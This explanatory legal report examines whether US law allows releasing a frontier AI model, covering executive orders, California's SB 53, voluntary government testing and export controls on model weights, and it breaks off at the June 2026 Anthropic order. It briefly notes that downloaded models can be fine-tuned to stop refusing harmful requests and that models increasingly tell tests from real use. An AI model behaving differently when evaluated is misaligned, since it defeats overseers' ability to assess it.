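# Is It Legal in the United States to Release an AI Model More Capable Than Any Existing One?

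## What counts as releasing a frontier model, and what kinds of rule could forbid it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones in existence. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly lead in building them. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also develop them, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Until 2026, American developers mostly decided for themselves when a new model was ready for the public. That April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. The White House responded by exploring government review of such models before release, for the first time in President Trump's second administration, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 study from the Center for Strategic and International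 Studies.

Whether the law could stop a release depends in part on what the developer does with the model's weights. These are numbers, learned in training, that set how strongly signals pass between the units of the network, and so how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has both the weights and the architecture (the layout of the network) can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer's help. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

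### Three ways to put a model to use

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. With hosted access, the weights stay on computers that the developer or a cloud provider controls, and users send prompts through an app or an API, which accepts requests from other software. In internal deployment, the developer uses the model for its own work, whether or not it later offers the model to the public.

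The distinctions between kinds of release are a little blurry. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own examples) without giving them the weights. "Open-weight" also doesn't quite mean "open source". Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, but under a restrictive license and without the training code.

An open-weight release is the only kind that cannot be undone. A company that hosts a model can correct a fault for every user at once, watch for misuse, or switch the model off. Once others have downloaded the weights, it can do none of this for their copies. GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where people share code and models, can take a copy down, which hinders casual users but not someone who has already saved the file. Users can also fine-tune a downloaded model until it stops refusing harmful requests. Developers can partly counter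 this by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates as up to ten times more effective against such tampering than defenses added later. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it remains unclear how to estimate rigorously the worst that a model could do after determined tampering.

Hosted access can still lead to harm that switching the model off does not undo. For example, someone may already have used the model to break into a network.

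The irreversible release of a record-setting model is, so far, mostly hypothetical, because the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* estimated the gap at less than a year, and in August the *Singapore Consensus* put it at only several months. The most capable model available has therefore lately been one that a company hosts, and a government that objects to it can still try to have it switched off. If a frontier model were released with open weights, the government could act only before the release.

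Under California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets an outside party use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software. This covers both hosted access and open weights. Giving outsiders the model mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, and neither does internal use. However, large developers must regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

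### Lawful unless a law forbids it

In American law, anyone may sell a product or give it away unless a law forbids it. The Consumer Product Safety Commission oversees about 10,000 types of product, from cribs to lawn mowers, and polices them "primarily after they have entered the stream of commerce", according to *The Consumer Product Safety Act*, a 2018 analysis by the Congressional Research Service.

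Even medicines could once be sold without federal approval. Until the early twentieth century, no federal law required drug makers to verify the quality of what they sold. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated and misbranded drugs but required no proof of safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Drug Approval Process*. Congress had to create the requirement of approval before sale, and it has done so only for some products. The Food and Drug Administration applies different rules to different products. New drugs and complex medical devices need proof of safety and effectiveness before they can be sold; X-ray machines and microwave ovens must meet performance standards; cosmetics and dietary supplements can generally be sold without prior approval. An AI model that no statute singles out is in roughly the same position as cosmetics.

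A licensing requirement, also called preclearance, makes an act unlawful until the government permits it. The plainest example is the U.S. Code's section on *New drugs*, which bars anyone from putting a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approved application is in effect. The company runs the laboratory, animal and human trials, and the FDA reviews the results.

Aircraft go through more stages. Under the U.S. Code's section on *Type certificates* (2019), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must issue a type certificate when it finds that a design meets minimum standards and performs properly. A production certificate then authorizes the manufacturer to build duplicates, and each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process for getting the first two certificates into seven phases, which include flight tests. The basic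 ban, however, is on flying. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions and exemption*, a person may not operate a civil aircraft in air commerce without an airworthiness certificate.

In an AI law, a ban modeled on the drug rule would apply when the model leaves the developer. That is the last moment at which anyone can control open weights, but the ban would not cover internal deployment. A ban on operation could cover internal deployment and hosted access, where one company runs the model, but it would be close to unenforceable against thousands of people running downloaded copies at home.

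In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying a process under which developers would release risky new models only after proof of safety, "just like an FDA drug", as Bloomberg Government reported in *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). An earlier proposal for approval regulation, *Certified Safe* (2024), argued that frontier developers all follow much the same steps, so a regulator could place checkpoints along them. It also cited the FAA's 2024 grounding of Boeing's 737-9 MAX until inspections were complete as an example of what a regulator can do after approval.

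One difficulty is how long a review would take. The FDA's average review of an innovative new drug takes six months, on top of the company's own trials. When open-weight competitors trail by only several months, a model held that long might spend most of its time at the frontier awaiting approval. The proposal also met pushback from the tech industry and other parts of the White House, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which Trump signed in June, authorizes no licensing requirement. An analysis on Just Security, a law and policy site, concluded that the order "slams the door" on an FDA for AI, yet sets up a government benchmark that a mandatory system would need.

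A legislature can require disclosure instead of a license. Under Senate Bill 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report covers such things as intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. No official has to approve the report. The law restrains release only through the developer's own promises, because a large developer must also publish a safety framework and comply with it, including anything it says about reviewing risks before deployment. The state attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations.

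Liability applies later still, once someone has been hurt and a court awards compensation or a prosecutor brings charges. It does not block the release itself, but the prospect of a lawsuit or prosecution can deter the developer.

### Whom each kind of rule binds

A government can use instruments of very different legal force to demand that a developer show it a model before release. Below the Constitution, these instruments rank roughly as follows.

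| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Everyone within its terms | Agencies, prosecutors or private plaintiffs, as the statute provides |
| Agency regulation | Everyone in the class it covers, if a statute authorizes the rule | The agency, with penalties that the statute allows |
| Order to one company | The company that receives it | The agency, usually subject to challenge in court |
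| Executive order | Federal agencies and officials | The president, through control of the executive branch |
| Voluntary agreement | Those who sign, on the terms they accepted | The parties, if the terms are binding at all |

Consumer product regulation shows how the levels work together, and how heavily the practical effect of a voluntary arrangement depends on the power behind it. Under a statute, the Consumer Product Safety Act, the Consumer Product Safety Commission has issued only about 40 mandatory rules and bans since 1972, partly because Congress told it in 1981 to defer in most cases to industry standards. The commission can order a company to recall a product, but generally only after a hearing, and the company can then go to federal court. According to the Congressional Research Service, the commission therefore usually negotiates a voluntary recall first. The company agrees knowing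 that the commission could try to order a recall if it refused.

A president can direct agencies by executive order, but cannot create a crime or a licensing system for private companies without authority from Congress or the Constitution. *Executive Order 14409* typically requires agencies to carry it out consistently with applicable law, and creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A later president can also rescind such an order in a day, as Trump did with President Biden's 2023 order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. But an executive order can tell an agency to use a power that Congress has already granted, and the agency's regulation or letter then binds the company. The June order left all such existing powers intact.

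Voluntary agreements already cover much of the American frontier. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before release, CSIS reports. A developer that declines to sign breaks no law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies voluntary participation as a likely gap in the review that the June order set up, because the review may miss important models if major developers stay out.

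### A standard that moves

A rule against releasing any model "more capable than existing systems" would need a way to identify such models. The phrase describes a rank, which can change whenever a new model is released. A model that sets a record in March may be ordinary by December. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the frontier a "moving relative benchmark". Capability is also hard to measure. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, performance on tests before release does not reliably predict what a model can do in real use, and it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

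Legislatures have therefore used proxies, chiefly training compute (the number of calculations that went into training), its cost, or the developer's revenue. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and places heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. A developer can estimate its operations in advance, so the statute can apply to a company that has only begun training. But compute doesn't measure ability, so the definition would miss a record-setting model trained efficiently enough to stay below the threshold and cover a mediocre one trained wastefully above it.

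That mismatch has probably grown. The *International AI Safety Report* says that since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from further training after the first run and from extra computing during use. California's total includes the further training but not the computing during use.

Any fixed number also becomes outdated. An earlier draft of the California bill let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but amendments removed that power, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The legislature then decides whether to act. Under *Executive Order 14409*, the director of the National Security Agency designates "covered frontier models" on the basis of a classified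 benchmark. This tests ability directly rather than by proxy, but only in cyber operations, and a developer cannot check its model against a secret threshold without the government's help.

### The short answer

Under the law as of early December 2026, a developer may generally release a model more capable than any other. No federal statute requires government approval before release, and in July the Congressional Research Service still described mandatory pre-release testing as something Congress might consider. State laws require disclosures, export controls can require a license for particular transfers, and the developer may be liable for harm that results from the release.

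The government has been stricter in practice. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress describes the result as de facto licensing without explicit authority from Congress. A court could decide whether export law authorizes the order Anthropic received, but it has no order to review in OpenAI's case because OpenAI agreed to a request.

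## Does any federal law require permission before release?

As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires developers to get government approval, pass a test, or even notify the government before releasing a general-purpose AI model. Two executive orders address related issues. President Biden's 2023 order required reports about the largest models, and President Trump's June 2026 order set up a review that developers may decline.

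### What Congress has enacted

The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (June 2025) found that Congress had enacted no law prohibiting AI or giving agencies broad authority over its development or use, and had mostly passed narrower provisions.

That finding is eighteen months old, but later evidence is consistent with it. The law firm Steptoe's tracker of federal AI bills (2026), last updated on August 3, listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of notice. Publishing an AI-generated image can violate the act, but the act puts no condition on releasing the model that made it.

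Congress did not pass a law in the autumn requiring permission before release. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. On September 29, leading AI executives signed an accord with Trump on the safety of frontier models, another voluntary measure. That month, federal power to block an unsafe model was only proposed, in a draft that senators were negotiating (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would also create federal oversight, but it has not become law either.

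Some narrower approval rules can still apply to a product built on a model. For example, a company that sells software for diagnosing disease may need the FDA's permission to market it as a medical device. This requirement depends on the software's intended use, not on how capable the underlying model is.

### The reporting rule of 2023

The federal government came closest to a mandatory notice rule under Biden. In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers to test their systems before public release. That October, Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023). It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president certain powers over private industry for national defense.

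Under the order, the Secretary of Commerce had to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious security risk. Until Commerce set its own technical definition, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure California later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

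These companies had to tell the government about their current and planned training runs and how they protected those runs from attack. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights and how the weights were secured. They had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behavior out of a model, and describe what they had done about any problems. Until the government issued testing guidance, the results had to include any tests the company had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had a separate duty.

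None of this required approval. A company could report that its model had done badly in testing and release it the next day without violating the order. The duty began when a company planned to train a model and continued whether or not the public ever got to use it.

Other parts of the order suggest that the Biden administration had not decided whether to go further. The order directed the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways to regulate or oversee models that might help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and the Commerce Department to study open weights. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications office, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but it wanted the government to keep that option for future models.

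In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, proposed making the reporting duty a standing regulation. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required quarterly reports, according to Steptoe (2024). Proposed rules are not binding, and four months later Trump revoked the order behind this one, Executive Order 14110, in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act.

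### The draft that Trump dropped

Trump's own order took two attempts. The White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to a signing on May 21, 2026, but called it off about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) traces the cancellation to a call that morning from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly passed on an industry fear that a voluntary review could become a licensing regime and slow American developers. Trump told reporters that the order might get in the way of the country's lead over China.

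The leaked draft would have let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", according to PPC Land (2026), which quotes the text at length. Some press reports, including CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* (2026), described this as 90 days before public release. The public could have waited longer, since the partners were to get the model first.

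Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft but acknowledged that the 90 days would put participating companies at a real disadvantage, because they would ship later than rivals that did not take part. They also doubted that the government had enough staff to carry it out, noting that companies had recently released six models in three months. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported a further concern that the arrangement might stop companies from sharing a model with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests.

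Trump signed a revised version on June 2 without a ceremony (Fortune, 2026). It shortened the review window from 90 days to 30. Otherwise, the passages on model review that PPC Land quotes from the draft match the signed order almost word for word, including the disclaimer of any licensing requirement. The drafters therefore responded to the fear of hidden licensing by shortening the review rather than by strengthening the legal guarantee.

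### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Most of the order concerns the government's own computer security. Section 3 is the part about releasing models. The Federal Register published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Section 3(a) gave several agencies 60 days, until August 1, to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). The government may share its assessments with developers "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that an intelligence agency therefore takes the lead in judging commercial products,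 using criteria that do not go through the public comment process typical of federal standards.

A model could exceed every other in biology or persuasion and still not qualify for the designation. A developer whose model does qualify becomes eligible for the voluntary framework, but the order doesn't require the developer to do anything.

Section 3(b) directed the agencies to design that framework so that a developer could ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model. The developer could also give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners. The developer and the government could choose those partners together, and the partners would get the model early so that they could strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community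 banks and local utilities as operators that might need such help.

Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) points out that the 30 days run before the release to partners, not before the release to the public. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and utilities on October 1 and to everyone else on November 1. The government's access could begin on September 1, two months before the public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer a week. The order sets no length for the partner stage and does not define "trusted partner".

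It also has no provision for what happens if the government finds something alarming. Officials can tell the developer, and presumably urge it to wait, but section 3 gives them no power to extend the review or object to the release. It sets no penalty for a developer that doesn't take part, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, warn clients of less direct consequences, such as a weaker position in bidding for government contracts or less chance of being chosen as a trusted partner.

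The order left the details, including the terms that protect a developer's secrets, to the framework. An official said in August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that the administration had still not published it in mid-October.

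### What section 3(c) does and does not do

The disclaimer in section 3(c) bars reading "this section" as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. The NSA therefore could not cite section 3 as authority to require developers to get its permission before releasing covered frontier models.

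The disclaimer in section 3(c) is a rule about how to read one section of the order. It does not guarantee that the government will leave releases alone. Lawyers' summaries sometimes blur this, as when Levi and colleagues describe the disclaimer as applying to everything in the order. The difference matters because under section 5, nothing in the order impairs "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". An agency therefore keeps any power Congress has already given it that can stop a release. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models in the same month that Trump signed the order. Section 3(c) does not settle whether export law supports what the department did.

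Nothing suggests that anyone wrote section 5 with AI models in mind. The same general provisions appear word for word in the 2025 order that revoked Biden's. They are standard language and have the same legal effect here as anywhere else.

Section 5 also provides that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. So a developer that received a demand for preclearance could not sue on the ground that the demand violated section 3(c). It would have to argue something else, most likely that no statute authorized the demand or that the demand was unconstitutional. It could still cite section 3(c) to show that the order did not authorize the demand.

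That argument could probably have been made without the disclaimer, since an executive order cannot create a licensing system by itself. The law firm Haug Partners suggests in *AI Regulation in Development?* that Trump may lack the power to compel participation in the framework without new legislation. If so, the president gave up little power in section 3(c). The section may matter mainly as a statement of policy, which a later order could drop. The White House reinforced that policy on the day of the signing with a post that read in part, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

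### Why CAISI cannot forbid a release

CAISI tests AI models for the Commerce Department but does not regulate them. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the department that develops measurements and technical standards. CAISI cannot forbid a release, because Congress has neither made it unlawful to release a model without CAISI's approval, as it has for new drugs without the FDA's, nor authorized CAISI to issue binding orders to developers.

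CAISI sees unreleased models because companies have agreed to show them. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service. The agreements did not provide for informing the public about the testing, and they did not include every frontier company. If CAISI found a serious danger in a model, it could warn the developer and other agencies, but the developer could still release the model unless another law prohibited it.

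The June order did not change this. It does not name CAISI, and it gives NIST's director only a consulting role in designing the framework. It may still make federal testing more thorough. A former federal official told CyberScoop that in earlier evaluations the companies did "a lot of hand holding" and largely provided the explanation of what a model could be expected to do. The official said the government now felt ready to examine models independently. Better testing would give officials more reason to object to a release but would not increase their power to prevent it.

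In August 2026, the administration's draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organization for companies that build state-of-the-art models stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. For now, a worrying result from CAISI can have legal force only if an agency with its own legal authority acts on it. The most important such agency so far is BIS, which is in the same department as CAISI and can require export licenses.

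## How do export controls treat model weights and online access?

Export controls are the only federal laws that officials have so far used to take frontier models offline. They regulate what leaves the country or reaches foreign nationals, not what a company may offer to the public. One odd result is that, on an ordinary reading, a developer needs no license to post a model's weights for anyone to download, but may need one to send the same weights privately to a single company abroad.

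The Commerce Department's power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The act lets the president regulate exports, along with certain high-risk activities of Americans, and directs the president to do so mainly through Commerce, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's audit office. BIS carries out the act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under these, a developer generally needs a license only if the answer to each of three questions is yes:

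1. Is the thing it sends an item "subject to the EAR"?
2. Is it exporting the item, reexporting it from one foreign country to another, or transferring it within a foreign country?
3. Does some provision require a license for that item, destination, recipient or use?

### Are weights technology or software?

The EAR cover commodities, software and technology. ECRA defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of another item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the EAR use "required" instead of "necessary". The EAR's definition also includes the word "models", but that word has been there since at least 1996 and has nothing to do with AI.

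Weights are plainly information, and nobody can run the model without them, but it is less clear whether they count as software or technology. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the only rule that has ever listed weights, describes AI models as "software programs" but lists their weights under the number 4E091, where the E stands for technology.

Whether weights count as technology or software makes little difference when a developer sends them abroad, since both are subject to the EAR. The distinction could matter a good deal inside the United States, because of how the regulations define an export.

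### What counts as an export

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines exports to include an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". Uploading weights to a server in Frankfurt qualifies, and so does carrying them there on a drive.

Under the same definition, a company also exports technology or source code, "but not object code", when it releases it to a foreign person inside the United States. The EAR treat this "deemed export" as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. BIS's *Deemed Exports* explains that permanent residents of the United States and "protected individuals" are exempt. The rule therefore mostly concerns people on temporary visas, such as students and many engineers.

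Source code is the text a programmer writes, and object code is the version a computer executes. Weights look more like object code, since a computer uses them and people can hardly read them. If the law treated weights as object code, a developer could give them to a foreign employee in San Francisco without that counting as an export.

In 2025, BIS evidently considered giving model weights to foreign employees an export. Its rule excused many of them from needing a license to receive weights, according to National Law Review, and that exception would have had little purpose otherwise. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also concludes that access to the weights is probably a release of technology.

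Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), technology or source code is released when a foreign person's inspection of an item "reveals" it, or when someone exchanges it with a foreign person orally or in writing. An engineer who opens the weight files has inspected them, whereas a chatbot user sees only the model's replies.

The same section covers passwords and other "access information". An employee who uses a password to open the weights for a foreign colleague needs any authorization that exporting the weights to that colleague would require.

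### The exclusion for published material

Open-weight releases fall outside the EAR because of one regulation, *§ 734.7 Published* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). Unclassified technology or software is no longer subject to the EAR once someone has made it "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example by posting it on a public website. The section applies regardless of how capable or dangerous the software is, so it covers a model more capable than any existing one.

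The exclusion has two exceptions, one for some encryption software and one for files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a firearm or its frame or receiver. BIS added the firearm exception in 2020 for files it considered dangerous, and it could try to do the same for model weights. The main sanctions statute protects "informational materials" from government controls, but export law has no equivalent limit, according to Harvard Law Review. A developer challenging such a rule would therefore have to rely mainly on the First Amendment.

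The exclusion applies when the developer *has made* the weights available, so the upload that publishes them might itself be an export of something not yet published. BIS once addressed this in official answers to exporters' questions. In *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, it told a scientist that the EAR did not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". Those answers are no longer in the regulations, but the current section still lists internet posting as a way to publish, which would make little sense if the posting itself needed a license.

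A more practical problem is that a developer that forbids users to pass the weights on has probably not published them in this sense. Many open-weight licenses allow copying but attach conditions, such as a ban on certain uses, and the section leaves unclear whether these conditions count as restrictions on "further dissemination". Charging for the weights is less of a problem, since the section expressly includes subscriptions that anyone may buy.

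The Harvard Law Review suggests that the exclusion might even protect a widely available hosted model. That seems doubtful for the model itself, because the public can get its answers but cannot obtain or share its weights.

### Two routes to a license requirement

If an item is still subject to the EAR, a license requirement usually comes from the Commerce Control List or Part 744 of the regulations.

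The list describes items by their technical features and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). For example, ECCN 3A090 covers chips above certain levels of processing performance. An exporter finds the entry that fits its product, checks whether that entry requires a license for the destination, and, if it does, looks for an exception. Items that are subject to the EAR but fit no entry are called "EAR99". They usually need no license unless they are going to an embargoed country or Part 744 restricts the user or use.

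Part 744 restricts exports based on who will receive an item and what they will do with it. These restrictions can apply to unlisted items, often when the exporter has "knowledge" of a prohibited use. BIS can also send a company an is-informed letter, which tells it that it now needs a license for stated exports. According to Mayer Brown, § 744.22(b) lets BIS do this when it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

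BIS can impose a license requirement by letter much faster than by writing a list entry. It does not have to publish the letter, set a technical threshold or impose the same requirement on competitors. A developer may therefore be unable to tell from the published regulations that it is about to need a license.

However, a letter settles only the third of the three questions above. Section 744.22(b) applies to exports, reexports and transfers of items subject to the EAR. BIS could use it to require a license before a company sends unpublished weights abroad, but the text does not let BIS do so for weights that are already public. The main dispute over the June 2026 order to Anthropic is whether the provision covers hosted access.

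Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead use a temporary part of the control list, ECCN 0Y521, to set out which models concern it. Every developer could then see the threshold.

### The control on weights that BIS never enforced

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS created ECCN 4E091, the only export control list entry written for model weights. The entry was part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Biden's reporting rule used the same figure.

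The Diffusion Rule required a license to send such weights to any country. BIS reasoned that thieves could copy stolen weights and send them anywhere instantly, so even a transfer to an ally carried some risk. The rule made an exception for qualifying companies based in 18 partners, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. For most of the world, BIS would presume that it should refuse a license. A section in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also extended the controls to some weights produced outside the United States.

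BIS excluded open-weight models from the controls, as it generally does with published material. It also exempted closed models built on open ones, unless the developer had added enough training of its own.

The threshold could also rise when a more advanced model was published. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, ECCN 4E091 did not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. A company with a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, for example, would have needed a license or an exception to send its weights abroad. If a rival then published a leading model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, ECCN 4E091 would no longer have covered the first company's weights. Releasing a record-setting open model would therefore have been lawful under the rule and could have lifted this control from other companies' closed models.

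The rule imposed "no new restrictions" on use through apps and APIs. BIS wanted foreign customers to keep using American models while the weights stayed in secure places.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The announcement did not repeal the rule, and GAO found a year later that the rule was still legally in effect. GAO also concluded that the non-enforcement policy was a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. For about eighteen months, then, the regulations contained a license requirement for the weights of large closed models, but the government had said it would not enforce it. Commerce did not cite that requirement among its grounds when it wrote to Anthropic in June 2026.

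BIS formalized the repeal on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The repeal removed ECCN 4E091, the control on model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. BIS's summary of the new rule describes controls on chips and data centers, but no replacement for the control on weights.

The November rule took effect the day it was published, and the public had 60 days afterwards to comment. A future control on weights could presumably take effect just as abruptly.

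### Cloud computing as a service

According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud, where the customer rents the use of a machine but never receives it, was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014.

BIS took a similar view of hosted software. A company could let people abroad use a program running on an American server without exporting anything, as long as those users could not download the program and did not receive code, a software license key or controlled technology. Hosted access to an AI model normally meets these conditions.

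BIS gave a further reason in 2016, when it explained what counts as a release. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS said that "potential access" to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. For example, a foreign engineer who has permission to open a file but never opens it has not received the technology in it.

Advisory opinions carry less legal weight than regulations, and these were not written with frontier models in mind. Hoefer (2026) observes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the EAR address the release of a file, but that a model replying to prompts in real time does not fit their categories well. Even so, companies have relied on the opinions for years, and Mayer Brown noted in June 2026 that they were still on BIS's website.

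The November 2026 rule narrows BIS's position on rented computing power. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips abroad if it knows that a data center will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is the computing power of about 2,500 chips that just meet the basic performance level in ECCN 3A090. A foreign data center that already has its chips may also need a license if it starts serving such customers at that scale.

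Here BIS regulated the chips rather than declaring remote use an export. The rule could affect an American developer that runs its model in foreign data centers for very large Chinese customers, but it has little bearing on someone who opens a chatbot in the United States.

### One model, three kinds of access

Suppose an American company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and it outperforms every other model, open or closed. If the company has not received an is-informed letter and the model includes no controlled encryption software, the ordinary rules would apply roughly as follows.

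| What the company does | Under the Diffusion Rule as written | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the weights openly | No license | No license |
| Sends unpublished weights to a foreign data center | License or exception needed for any country | Usually no license |
| Gives a foreign national in Ohio hosted access | No new restriction | Usually no license |

Once the company posts the weights without restrictions, they are no longer subject to the EAR, no matter who downloads them or where that person lives. But if the company shares the weights with foreign partners a month before posting them, the EAR apply to that transfer because the weights are still unpublished.

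Sending the unpublished weights to a data center in Ireland is clearly an export. But now that ECCN 4E091 is gone, the weights of a general-purpose model probably don't fall under any entry on the Commerce Control List, so the company usually wouldn't need a license. It would need one if the data center were in an embargoed country or if Part 744 restricted the recipient.

It is unclear whether some older entry might cover the weights as technology "required" to develop or produce a listed item. That seems more plausible for a model built specifically to design such an item than for a general-purpose one. Misapplying export rules can be expensive. In February 2026 the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the transactions, after its compliance staff applied the wrong legal test to some reexports, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export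 Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

Suppose the user in Ohio is an Indian graduate student on a student visa. The student types prompts and reads the replies but never sees the weights or the source code. Under BIS's past guidance, the company has not released the model to the student, so there is no deemed export to India and the company does not need a license. If the student had a green card, the deemed-export rule would not apply.

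A model's answers are harder to classify than the model itself. Harvard Law Review reports that Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has raised the possibility that a single answer could be "technology" if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. An answer that revealed an unpublished method for making a controlled machine might then be a deemed export, even though access to the model was not. The company would have trouble predicting which answers would qualify.

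Part 744 restricts some services that Americans knowingly provide to foreign military-intelligence agencies, under ECRA's separate power over the activities of Americans. A company that knowingly sold hosted access to such an agency could need a license even if it exported no item.

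## Was the June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models lawful?

The order was probably lawful in stopping Anthropic from sending its models' weights abroad, though its breadth is open to challenge. It was probably unlawful in stopping ordinary customers from using the models online. No court ruled on either point, because the government withdrew the order after 18 days. A customer who sued might have lost even with the better argument, since Congress has given courts little room to review export decisions.

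### Eighteen days in June

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards against cyber misuse. Reuters quotes a person close to the company as saying that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026).

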